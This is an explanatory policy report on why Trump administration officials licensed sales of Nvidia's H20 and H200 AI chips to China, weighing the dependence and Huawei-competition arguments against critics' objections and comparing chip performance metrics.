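# Why Trump administration officials chose to sell lesser AI chips to China

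## The chips, the rules and the reversal of July 2025

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Most of these chips come from Nvidia, a California company whose processors train and run many of the world's leading AI models. In April 2025 the administration of President Donald Trump went further than the Biden administration had and blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for Chinese buyers. It reversed that decision in July, and in December 2025 Trump also allowed sales of the much stronger H200. Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, gave most of the public reasons. Former Biden officials and others objected that the sales would help China catch up in a technology with military uses.

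### Chips and licences

An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies these weights by other numbers billions of times. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while a graphics processing unit, or GPU, does thousands. Nvidia first sold GPUs for video games and later developed its AI chips from them. A chip's usefulness for AI depends on how fast it calculates, its memory bandwidth (how quickly it can move data in and out of its memory) and its interconnect bandwidth (how quickly it can exchange data with other chips).

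Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its weights as they go. For a leading model, this takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, so calculating speed and interconnect matter most. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. A language model writes its answer a small piece at a time, and for each piece the chip has to fetch weights from memory again. Often the chip could calculate faster than its memory can supply the weights. The H20 has modest calculating speed but very fast memory, so it is poor at training and good at inference. The two kinds of work overlap, however, because developers now train models partly by having them write huge numbers of practice answers, which is inference.

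An export licence is permission from the US Commerce Department to ship a controlled product to a given buyer or country. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and handles the applications. The effect of a licence requirement depends on how officials treat those applications. Under a "presumption of denial" they refuse nearly all of them, while under case-by-case review they may approve many. An administration can therefore close a market and reopen it without changing the regulations, as the Trump administration more or less did with the H20.

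### The Biden controls

Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, set out the aim of the Biden controls at a technology conference three weeks before the first rules appeared (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said Washington had long kept to a "sliding scale", under which it was enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors. He thought this no longer sufficed for technologies as fundamental as advanced logic and memory chips, in which the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

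Biden's officials chose a fixed limit on how good the chips sold to China could be, so the gap between what Americans and Chinese can buy grows with every new generation of American chips. Under a sliding scale, they would have let China buy better chips each time American chips improved.

The Biden administration designed its export controls from the start to leave a legal market in weaker chips. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists three aims behind the rules of October 2022 and their update a year later. Officials wanted to cut China off from advanced AI chips, keep it from making or finding substitutes, and limit the damage to American companies by letting them go on selling China less advanced chips.

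The October 2022 rules restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both calculating speed and interconnect bandwidth. In response, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with slower interconnect. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* faults BIS for relying too heavily on interconnect speed, which manufacturers could understate or make adjustable after sale. It also faults BIS for underestimating what developers could achieve with large numbers of weaker chips.

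In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the test. It dropped interconnect bandwidth as a criterion and added "performance density" to stop buyers from getting around the limit with many small chips, according to its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The main measure, total processing performance, is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, which is the main limit, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the chip's area.

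BIS set a second band below the main limit. According to Export Compliance Daily, it covered chips with a score from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. BIS explained that chips weaker than those it had restricted in 2022 were still useful for training AI with military applications. Sellers of chips in this band had to notify the government, which had 25 days to decide whether a sale needed a licence. For chips above the main limit, officials would presume denial for China and every other country under a US arms embargo. The licence requirement also covered companies headquartered in those countries, wherever they took delivery.

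Nvidia then built the H20. Its total processing performance is just under 2,400, and its density is low enough to keep it out of the lower band too. The 2023 test did not limit memory bandwidth and no longer limited interconnect bandwidth, and Nvidia gave the chip plenty of both. For more than a year, Nvidia could ship H20s to China without seeking US government approval.

### The diffusion rule and its end

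In their last week in office, Biden's officials extended the controls to the whole world with what became known as the diffusion rule. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), exporters would need a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the unpublished weights of certain advanced models, to any country. The rule made exceptions for some buyers and sorted countries into three tiers. A small group of close allies could buy almost freely, China and other embargoed countries stayed shut out, and the rest of the world, the largest group, faced limits on how much computing power each country could import. One purpose was to stop Chinese companies from getting chips, or access to them, through third countries. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply.

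Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration withdrew the rule. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), states that the rule would have burdened American companies, stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply it and promised a replacement. A year later, Nvidia was still telling investors that the scope, timing and requirements of that replacement were uncertain.

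White House advisers based their case on competition. Sacks worried that the United States would lose market share abroad, because a country that could not get enough Nvidia chips would eventually buy from Huawei, the Chinese company that is Nvidia's main rival abroad. Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House policy adviser on AI, objected to a world of "GPU haves and GPU have-nots". The complaint about second-class treatment had some basis. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank that did not oppose export controls in principle, also noted that the rule had sparked a backlash from allies and partners.

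All of this concerned countries other than China. On the day it withdrew the diffusion rule, BIS also issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and warned of the possible consequences of letting American chips train or run Chinese AI models. Kessler spoke of sharing American AI with "trusted foreign countries" and keeping it from adversaries. On May 21 Krishnan said that concern about chips inside China was "bipartisan and broad". In the spring of 2025 officials were already arguing that customers whom America turns away will go to Huawei, which they would later use to justify the H20 sales. They had not yet applied this argument to China, Huawei's largest market.

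### The H20, April to July 2025

When Krishnan spoke, the H20 had been off the Chinese market for six weeks. According to a securities filing by Nvidia (2025), the government told the company on April 9 that it now needed a licence to send H20s to China, and on April 14 that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future". The stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of them. BIS's 2023 test had ignored both kinds of bandwidth.

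Some evidence supported the worry. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters story, quotes a policy group arguing that the Chinese company Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility for training a large model. The group thought this very likely broke existing rules on supercomputers, and thought the same of the machine on which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had trained its V3 model. These were the group's inferences, not government findings, but they show that the supercomputer risk was more than a pretext.

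Nvidia first estimated a charge of $5.5 billion for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use. It had designed the chip mainly for China, so it could not simply sell it to other customers. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's shares fell almost 7% in after-hours trading, and that the new controls also covered the MI308, a comparable chip from its American competitor AMD. In its results for the quarter, Nvidia (2025) put the final charge at $4.5 billion. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, and had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter.

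On July 10 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump at the White House. On July 14 Nvidia announced that the government had assured the company it would grant licences. The next day Sacks and Lutnick publicly defended the decision, mainly by arguing that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

The government kept the April requirement but promised to approve applications. It did not say that H20s could no longer end up in a supercomputer. Officials had been concerned in April with what a Chinese buyer might do with H20s, but by July they were concerned with what China would do without them. Both concerns can be valid, since a ban could help Huawei and sales could help Tencent train large models. An official who wants to sell therefore has to show that the gain from holding back Huawei is larger than the harm from helping Tencent.

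Licences began to arrive in August, but very little trade followed. Nvidia later said its H20 revenue under them was about $60 million, a little over 1% of its H20 sales in the few weeks before the April licence requirement stopped shipments.

### The Action Plan and the export order

On July 23, nine days after Nvidia's announcement, Trump's staff published a general AI strategy and Trump signed an executive order on exports. Both documents promote what officials called the American technology stack, which consists of US chips and the cloud services, software and AI models that run on them.

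The third part of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, on international policy, aims to turn the American lead in AI into "an enduring global alliance" and to keep adversaries from free-riding on American innovation (full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The plan calls for the United States to sell the whole AI stack to all countries "willing to join America's AI alliance". Failing to meet their demand would be an "unforced error", according to the plan, because those countries would turn to America's rivals. Sacks had used the same reasoning against the diffusion rule.

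America's AI Action Plan described advanced computing power as essential to both the economy and new military capabilities, and concluded that denying it to foreign adversaries was a matter of national security. It recommended that agencies look into location verification, features that would reveal where a chip is, to make sure that chips are not in "countries of concern". It also called for closer monitoring of smuggling routes and new controls on the components of chipmaking machines. It called on allies to adopt American controls and not "backfill", that is, sell China what American companies may not. If allies backfilled anyway, Washington should consider tariffs and other penalties.

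The document only recommends working with industry to "explore" location verification, and a plan of this kind does not bind exporters. Defense One (2025) therefore overstated it by describing it as imposing tracking requirements on advanced chips, and suggested it might calm people worried about China's access to them.

Trump's narrower order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme for "full-stack" export packages. Groups of companies would each propose a package including chips and data-centre equipment, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications, and name the countries they meant to sell to. The government would back the chosen packages with loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and diplomatic help. Every proposal had to comply with US export controls. The order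 does not name China, though one stated aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. A White House fact sheet from the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), describes the customers as "allies and partners worldwide".

There is a good case that the H20 decision does not fit the Plan. The Plan treats advanced chips in a country of concern as a failure of enforcement, yet days earlier the administration had promised to license the H20 for sale to China, the country it was most concerned about. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, told Semafor that chips like the H20 were essential for training and running the most capable AI models, and that China still could not make them at scale. If he is right, the H20 is advanced computing power in any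 ordinary sense. It is also awkward for the administration to threaten allies with tariffs for filling China's orders while approving some of those orders itself.

The H20 sales can also be read as consistent with the Plan, which names no chip and sets no performance limit. Since it doesn't define "advanced", the obvious standard is the 2023 test, and the H20 falls below that test's limits. The Plan's section on computing power is about stopping chips from reaching China illegally, and licensed H20 sales are legal. The only new controls it proposes are on chipmaking equipment. Biden's officials had also allowed H20 sales, and had meant from the beginning to leave American companies some business in weaker chips.

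This defence is the better reading of the text, but it shows only that the Plan left room for H20 sales. It gives no reason for making them. The passages that favour exports cannot supply one, because they are about countries that join an American alliance, and that alliance is meant to compete with China. The defence also does not extend to the H200, which is far above the 2023 limit. The grounds for selling to China therefore have to come from what officials said outside the Plan. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, argued briefly on Fox News, in remarks Semafor also quotes, that if China does not buy American chips it will make its own, and that with its home market to itself it might jump ahead.

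### Later decisions, to December 2026

- August 2025: The government began to license H20 sales, and officials said they expected at least 15% of the revenue.
- September 2025: Chinese antitrust regulators found, provisionally, that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them degraded chips.
- October 2025: The Senate passed a defence bill with the GAIN AI Act, which would have limited the administration's freedom to loosen chip controls; Congress left it out of the final law.
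- December 8, 2025: Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, but not its leading Blackwell chips.
- January 2026: BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips.
- February 2026: The government granted the first licences, for small amounts of H200s; each chip had to pass through the United States for inspection and incurred a 25% tariff.
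- By August 2026: The Chinese government had restricted purchases, and Nvidia reported that it had shipped only a fraction of the H200s its licences allowed.
- November 19, 2026: A new US rule took effect that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.
- Early December 2026: Congress was weighing stricter controls on chip sales to China in its annual defence bill.

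## The argument that sales keep China dependent on American technology

On July 15, 2025, the day after Nvidia announced that H20 licences were on the way, Lutnick told CNBC that he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". According to Quartz, he said China was "more than capable of building their own" chips. He argued that the United States should therefore keep "one step ahead of what they can build" so that the Chinese go on buying. He ranked the H20 fourth in Nvidia's range.

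Sacks defended the decision the same day, mostly as a way to compete with Huawei. He called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and wanted American companies to take market share from Huawei, as Lowe reported in *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (2025). He also expected the sales to blunt Huawei's push for more of the global market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). Less than four weeks earlier, in Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition* (2025), he had said that "restricting China makes sense" and that the markets to win were in the rest of the world. Inside Trade's *White House adviser* (2025) quotes his September 18 social media post: "It's time for Washington to update its assumptions with regard to export controls." He argued that American chip companies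 must be free to sell the technology stack abroad, subject to security requirements.

*How David Sacks crashed and burned in the White House* (The Verge, 2026) reports that Sacks had lost his White House post by May 2026. The argument outlasted his tenure. In November, Caputo and Curi's *Scoop* (2026) still credited Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month, with persuading Trump and Lutnick that selling weaker chips to China keeps it from developing its own.

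The argument has four premises:

1. Developers who build on Nvidia chips and CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, tend to stay with them.
2. If American companies do not sell to China, Huawei gains the revenue and scale to improve its chips and export them.
3. The Chinese government will let its companies stay dependent.
4. The United States gains more from this than it loses by handing over the computing power.

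Lutnick's argument relied mainly on developers' habits and Sacks's on Huawei's revenue, so one could be right even if the other is wrong. But both fail if Beijing refuses the chips, or if the chips help Chinese AI more than they hurt Huawei.

### Why developers stay with Nvidia

Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and build on a large body of existing CUDA code. A company that moves to Huawei's chips has to rewrite or retune much of this code, and its first results will probably be slow and buggy. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a podcast discussion of the H20 decision, lists this among the arguments for selling, since Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips will keep using CUDA.

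DeepSeek's experience in 2025 supports the premise. The Financial Times reported that the company tried, at the Communist Party's insistence, to train its latest model on Huawei chips but failed because of persistent technical problems. In a 2025 letter to the Commerce Department, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, cited that report and concluded that Chinese developers would have no viable alternative to American chips for the foreseeable future.

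That conclusion now looks too strong. The Chinese developer Zhipu produced its GLM-5 model entirely on Chinese chips, according to *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings. By June 2026 DeepSeek had adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). Running a finished model is easier than training one, so V4 is weaker evidence than GLM-5. Still, a determined company can evidently switch to Chinese chips, though doing so takes time and reduces performance.

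Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent would rather not rely on Huawei for chips, because it competes with them in cloud computing and AI models. The analyst Paul Triolo, whom Brookings quotes, thinks large H200 purchases "could slow adoption of domestic alternatives" and give Chinese developers less reason to adapt their software to local hardware. Triolo was explaining why Beijing might refuse the chips, but his reasoning largely matches Lutnick's argument for selling them. Lutnick is probably right about companies that are free to choose their chips.

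### Whether Huawei needs the customers

The Trump team hoped that Nvidia would draw demand away from Chinese chipmakers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that this would deprive them of the revenue and customer feedback they need to improve their products. The argument assumes that Huawei needs more customers, but critics replied that its problem is a shortage of chips.

Ben Buchanan, Biden's White House adviser on AI, made this case in a New York Times essay of July 2025, reprinted as DT Next's *Ceding leverage*. His main figure came from Trump administration officials, who had estimated the month before that China could make only about 200,000 AI chips a year. American chipmakers were selling more than 10 million. Buchanan added that Huawei's chips perform worse than advanced American ones, and that Huang had exaggerated Huawei's abilities to get the ban lifted. In December, Buchanan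 and Matt Pottinger, who had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, put China's total output of computing power at 1% to 3% of that of American companies (*Trump Is Doubling Down on His Disastrous A.I. Chip Policy*, 2025).

In a briefing at the Council on Foreign Relations that same month, Chris McGuire said the H200 was six times better than the best chip then available to China, and that the Chinese did not plan to make anything as good for two years. He doubted they could make a dramatically better chip within a decade.

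If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales in China add to the country's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. They could also help Huawei abroad, because a Chinese company that buys from Nvidia leaves a Huawei chip free for export. Lutnick's claim that China is "more than capable" of building its own chips is also hard to reconcile with the administration's estimate a month earlier that China's output was 200,000 chips.

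The best reply is that production limits are temporary and revenue helps to remove them. A chipmaker that sells more can spend more on research and new factories, and it learns from customers who find faults. But Huawei depends less on sales for money than an ordinary company does. Buchanan and Pottinger write that China has put around $200 billion into its chip industry since 2014, and in December 2025 there were reports of another $70 billion. The Trump team's case is stronger on customers, because government money cannot replace feedback from demanding ones, but Beijing can order Chinese companies to become Huawei's customers.

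Chipmaking equipment is harder to replace than either. Ball (2025) told a House hearing that Huawei and other Chinese companies make all their advanced AI chips with machines from ASML, a Dutch company. Dutch rules still allow some of these machines into China for making older chips, and Chinese companies stockpile them or move them to more advanced production lines. If Ball is right, blocking the machines would do more to hold Huawei back than selling Nvidia chips would.

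The figure of 200,000 dates from mid-2025 and may change. Huawei expected to match the H200 at the end of 2027 at the earliest, a date Buchanan and Pottinger thought optimistic. It is also working on a design that stacks chips, which could reduce its need for the most advanced manufacturing machines. Even so, the June 2026 Brookings commentary, which is generally positive about Chinese chips, concedes that a shortage of computing power has left Chinese models months behind American ones. As of mid-2026, then, Chinese demand for AI chips still seems to have exceeded domestic supply.

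### Whether Beijing would allow it

Buchanan and Pottinger thought Chinese leaders would accept the chips but not let China become dependent on them. In their account, China did this with solar panels, electric vehicles and telecommunications equipment. It imported Western technology until its own producers caught up, then cut the American companies out. They cite President Xi Jinping, who has compared a country without its own core technology to a house built on another person's foundation. They also cite the Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the ruling party, which reported that Chinese companies would use Nvidia's advanced chips only until they could switch to domestic ones.

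Sullivan made the same comparison in The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*. Tesla's leaders had expected that a foothold in China and good relations with its government would pay off. Sullivan saw some logic in this but said that such bets had repeatedly failed because of technology transfer, theft or "just brutal competition". He also pointed out that China's leaders had set out to end their dependence on American chips long before the export controls.

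The comparison is inexact because a foreign company that makes cars in China trains local workers and suppliers, while a Chinese company that imports finished chips learns much less about how to manufacture them. The examples are therefore weak evidence that H20 sales would teach Huawei to build better chips, but they are better evidence of what the Chinese government wants, which is what this premise is about.

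Brookings offers a closer parallel in payment cards. In the early 2000s Chinese authorities kept Visa and Mastercard out of the domestic market, although their networks were better than UnionPay, the young Chinese one. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard did not process its first domestic transaction until 2024, and Visa was still waiting for a licence in 2026. Merchants put up with worse service for years so that UnionPay could grow, and Chinese officials could likewise ask AI developers to put up with worse chips.

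Chinese companies wanted American chips. Alibaba and Tencent were reportedly pressing their government for access to Nvidia's H200 in December 2025. But Beijing had already signalled, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, that it would make customers keep using Huawei products and let foreign chips fill only the gaps. Under that policy, Chinese companies can use Nvidia chips without Huawei losing its market.

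Washington's reversals on the H20 had also given Beijing a good reason to be wary of depending on American chips. If Chinese officials approved large H200 purchases, Washington might block sales of that chip too, after companies had built their models around it.

### What the sales would cost

Sullivan objected mainly that the administration was selling China what it most lacked. He told The Verge that China's main constraint was "not power, not money, not talent. It's chips". In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), he called the H200 sales "solving China's problem for it". As evidence, he cited DeepSeek's chief executive, who had repeatedly named computing power as the company's main difficulty.

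Sullivan also thought the sales would defeat their own purpose. Sacks wanted the world to run on the whole American technology stack, including AI models. Chinese companies had struggled to build data centres abroad because they could not get enough chips. If Tencent and Alibaba could buy Nvidia's H200, they could build those data centres and offer Chinese AI models to the rest of the world, in competition with American developers.

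According to Semafor's *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global*, administration officials did not regard Chinese companies as a serious threat to American cloud companies abroad, partly because the volume of H200s would be "too low to matter". The government could control the number sold because every sale needed a licence.

This answer undercuts Sacks's reason for selling. If the volume is too low to help Chinese AI companies much, it is also too low to take many customers from Huawei. Lutnick's version of the argument might still hold, because a fairly small number of chips could be enough to keep developers writing for CUDA.

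The fullest defence of the sales from outside the government is the Brookings commentary of February 2026. It starts from an article by Sullivan and Tal Feldman, which argued that the right policy depends on whether AI is heading towards superintelligence (systems far better than people at all mental tasks) or a long plateau. If superintelligence is close and only the best American chips can produce it, delaying China by a few years might decide the contest, and a strict blockade makes sense. The commentary argues that progress had slowed, that leading models had become hard to tell apart, and that most of the value would come from applications. On that view, controls do little for security and shut American companies out of the world's biggest chip market, leaving it to Chinese companies.

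The commentary adds that the controls had not worked well, since DeepSeek and Alibaba had produced popular, capable models despite them. As safeguards, the H200 licences required sellers to check their customers to prevent military use and capped sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers.

AI progress did not plateau in 2026. By May, Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed American national security officials, and the White House was considering government review of new models before release. If policy should depend on the speed of progress, as Brookings accepts, the events of 2026 favour tighter controls. The commercial part of the defence does not depend on a plateau, but Sullivan countered that Nvidia warned in 2022 that the controls would cost it a lot of money, and its market value then rose from under $400 billion to several trillion over the next three years.

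### What China bought

Chinese companies readily bought Nvidia's weaker chips while both governments allowed it. Nvidia earned $12 billion to $15 billion from the H20 in 2024, according to Brookings. After the July 2025 reversal, Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns. OODA Loop's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*, summarising the Financial Times, links the order partly to Lutnick's interview, which some senior Chinese leaders found "insulting". Talk of addiction recalls the opium that British merchants sold in China in the nineteenth century. Lutnick's words probably hastened a decision that Beijing had other reasons to take. It was at least unwise to announce a plan that could work only if the Chinese government accepted it.

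Nvidia made roughly $60 million in licensed H20 sales after the reversal, so Brookings is nearly right that it never sold any.

The H200 had a similar start. Within a week of Trump's announcement in December 2025, Sacks doubted that the plan would work. "They're rejecting our chips," he said, and he thought China had worked out the American strategy, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). By mid-May 2026, Chinese companies had bought no H200s. Trump said they "chose not to" because they wanted to develop their own chips.

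American officials had meanwhile approved many chip sales. On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the release of the licensing records. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, and that BIS had approved 879,868 by May 11. These included 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. The approved total is more than four times the 200,000 chips that officials had estimated China could make in a year, which is hard to reconcile with describing the volumes as "too low to matter".

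The approvals permitted sales, but on July 14, two months after the date of those totals, Kessler, the head of BIS, told the same House committee that "very few" H200s and equivalent chips had shipped. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that his statement covered both mainland China and Hong Kong.

Sales then rose sharply. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter it reported on November 17 (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). If an H200 costs around $25,000, that is nearly 100,000 chips, or about half of the 200,000. Nvidia announced at the same time that it had stopped these shipments, and it left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast. The halt put the future of the licensing arrangement in doubt, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping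 US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Many of the chips may not have reached a Chinese data centre. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* that H200s were piling up in Hong Kong in November because Beijing was holding back import approvals. Meanwhile, in Washington, Kessler had been pressing his staff to approve exports, sometimes over the objections of other departments.

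This record is strong evidence against the premise that Beijing would allow dependence, but much weaker evidence about the other three premises. Chinese developers got too few new Nvidia chips to show whether CUDA would have kept them on Nvidia's chips, and Huawei faced too little competition at home to show whether lost sales would have hurt it. Beijing's refusal even suggests that Chinese officials took the danger of dependence seriously.

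The low sales also do not prove Sullivan wrong about the harm of selling. A government short of computing power can still turn chips down if it cares more about having its own industry in ten years than about having better models now. Supporters of the sales cannot cite the small transfer as evidence that selling was safe, because BIS had approved far more chips than China took, and the number stayed low mostly because of Beijing.

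## What counts as a lesser chip

Trump's officials defended the sales partly by playing down the chips. In July 2025 Lutnick told CNBC that China would get "the fourth one down" from Nvidia, "not our second best stuff, not even our third best", according to Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China*. Sacks also spoke to CNBC and called the H20 a "deprecated chip", Lowe reported. In software, a deprecated product still works, but its maker advises people to stop using it. On August 11 Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and "an old chip that China already has", according to Michigan Public (2025).

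These descriptions are based on different standards. Lutnick compared the H20 with other American chips. "Deprecated" and "obsolete" refer to age, and Trump's claim that China "already has" the chip refers to what Chinese companies can make. The H20 is much weaker than Nvidia's H100 but newer, having come out in late 2023.

### Four possible rules

A government could turn Lutnick's remark into a rule that lets China buy chips ranked a set number of places behind the best American one. China could then buy better chips whenever Nvidia released a new generation, regardless of what Huawei could make. A ranking also doesn't measure how much chips differ in performance, so the fourth-best chip might be nearly as good as the best or many times worse.

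On the day he called the H20 obsolete, Trump said he might allow sales of a Blackwell chip with "30% to 50%" taken off, The Sun's *Trump considers allowing Nvidia to sell AI chips in China* reported. He compared this to selling other countries fighter jets with "20% less than we have", according to Capital Brief's *Trump opens door to selling downgraded Nvidia Blackwell chip to China*. He did not say whether the cut would apply to the chip's calculating speed, its memory or both. A percentage cut would also let China buy better chips as American ones improve.

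A margin rule compares the chip with the best Chinese one. Lutnick hinted at this in the same CNBC interview, when he spoke of keeping "one step ahead of what they can build". Representative Moolenaar turned this into a proposal in a July 18 letter to Lutnick, which the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) published. He wrote that comparing the H20 with other American chips was "the wrong comparison". He argued that the test should be how much better it was than the chips China could make in useful numbers.

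In his second letter, of August 25, Moolenaar explicitly rejected both "our fourth best chip" and a 50% cut as standards. He proposed instead letting China buy chips at most marginally better than the best it can produce at commercial scale. Intelligence agencies would assess Chinese chipmaking every year, and BIS would use their findings to set limits on total processing performance, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. Moolenaar also warned that the United States could suffer "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips" unless China's total computing power was kept to 10% of America's, counting the chips it makes as well as those it buys.

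The last option is a fixed limit like the one of 2023, which stays where it is until officials change it.

### Scoring the chips

The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula for total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can do per second. The formula doubles it because the industry counts each multiplication and each addition as a separate operation. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

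There is one trap in the brochures. Nvidia's chips can skip some calculations when many of the numbers are zeros, and the company advertises the speed they reach this way, which is twice the ordinary speed. Exporters have to use the ordinary speed. Nvidia lists the H200 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second with this shortcut, so the right figure is 1,979 trillion. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. The same method gives these scores for the other chips:

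| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | – | about 12,000 | 3.2 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| B200 (Blackwell) cut by 50% | 2,250 | 18,000 | depends on the cut |
| B200 cut by 30% | 3,150 | 25,200 | depends on the cut |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8.0 |

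*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, puts the H200 about 32% ahead of Huawei's 910C in processing power and 50% ahead in memory bandwidth.

Even after the 30% to 50% cut that Trump proposed, a Blackwell chip would have been far stronger than any chip China could then legally buy. A B200 cut by 50% would still beat the H200 by about 14%, and one cut by 30% would beat it by 59%. The B200 was also not the best Blackwell. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, estimates that the best American chips had about five times the processing power of the 910C, which makes their score roughly 60,000. Half of that is nearly twice the H200's score.

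Of the chips in the table, the 2023 limit allows only the H20. A rule that allows only chips ranked fourth or lower gives the same result for 2025 if the H100 and H200 tie for third behind two Blackwell models, so Lutnick's description was fair by processing power. But when Nvidia releases a better generation, every older chip drops a place, and the H200 becomes "fourth best" even though the rule hasn't changed. A 50% cut allows the H20, H100, H200 and the halved Blackwell.

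The margin rule is harder to apply. The H20 has only a fifth of the 910C's processing power but about 25% more memory bandwidth. So Trump was right that China had a similar chip if he meant processing power, but not if he meant memory bandwidth. BIS would have to decide whether 25% counts as marginal, though Moolenaar clearly thought the H20 was too good to sell. The H200 beats the 910C on both measures, so it would probably fail the rule.

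Officials would also have to decide which Chinese chips count. McGuire notes that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, illicitly produced nearly three million silicon dies for Huawei's AI chips. He suspects that few, if any, 910Cs were made entirely from Chinese silicon. If so, China's best chip "at commercial scale" may be weaker than the 910C. Huawei also planned 2026 chips with less processing power than the 910C, so a margin rule could become stricter as well as looser.

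*Back to the Future*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, argues that any rule that loosens as Chinese chips improve gives Beijing another reason to support Huawei, because each better Huawei chip also forces Washington to allow a better Nvidia one. Moolenaar's 10% cap would weaken this incentive, since stronger chips would use up the allowance faster.

### Why one number misleads

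TPP leaves out memory, which is the H20's strong point. Suppose a model's weights take up 70 gigabytes. To write each small piece of an answer, a chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory. The H100 can do this about 48 times a second and the H20 about 57 times. That makes the H20 nearly a fifth faster at this task, although it has only 15% of the H100's processing power. In training, where processing power is usually the limit, it would take almost seven H20s to do the work of one H100.

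The example makes the H20 look slightly better than it is. A chip that answers many users at once can read the weights once and use them for everyone, so calculating speed matters more as the number of users grows. Reading a long question also takes a lot of calculation. The H20 beats the H100 at some inference, probably a good deal of it, but not all.

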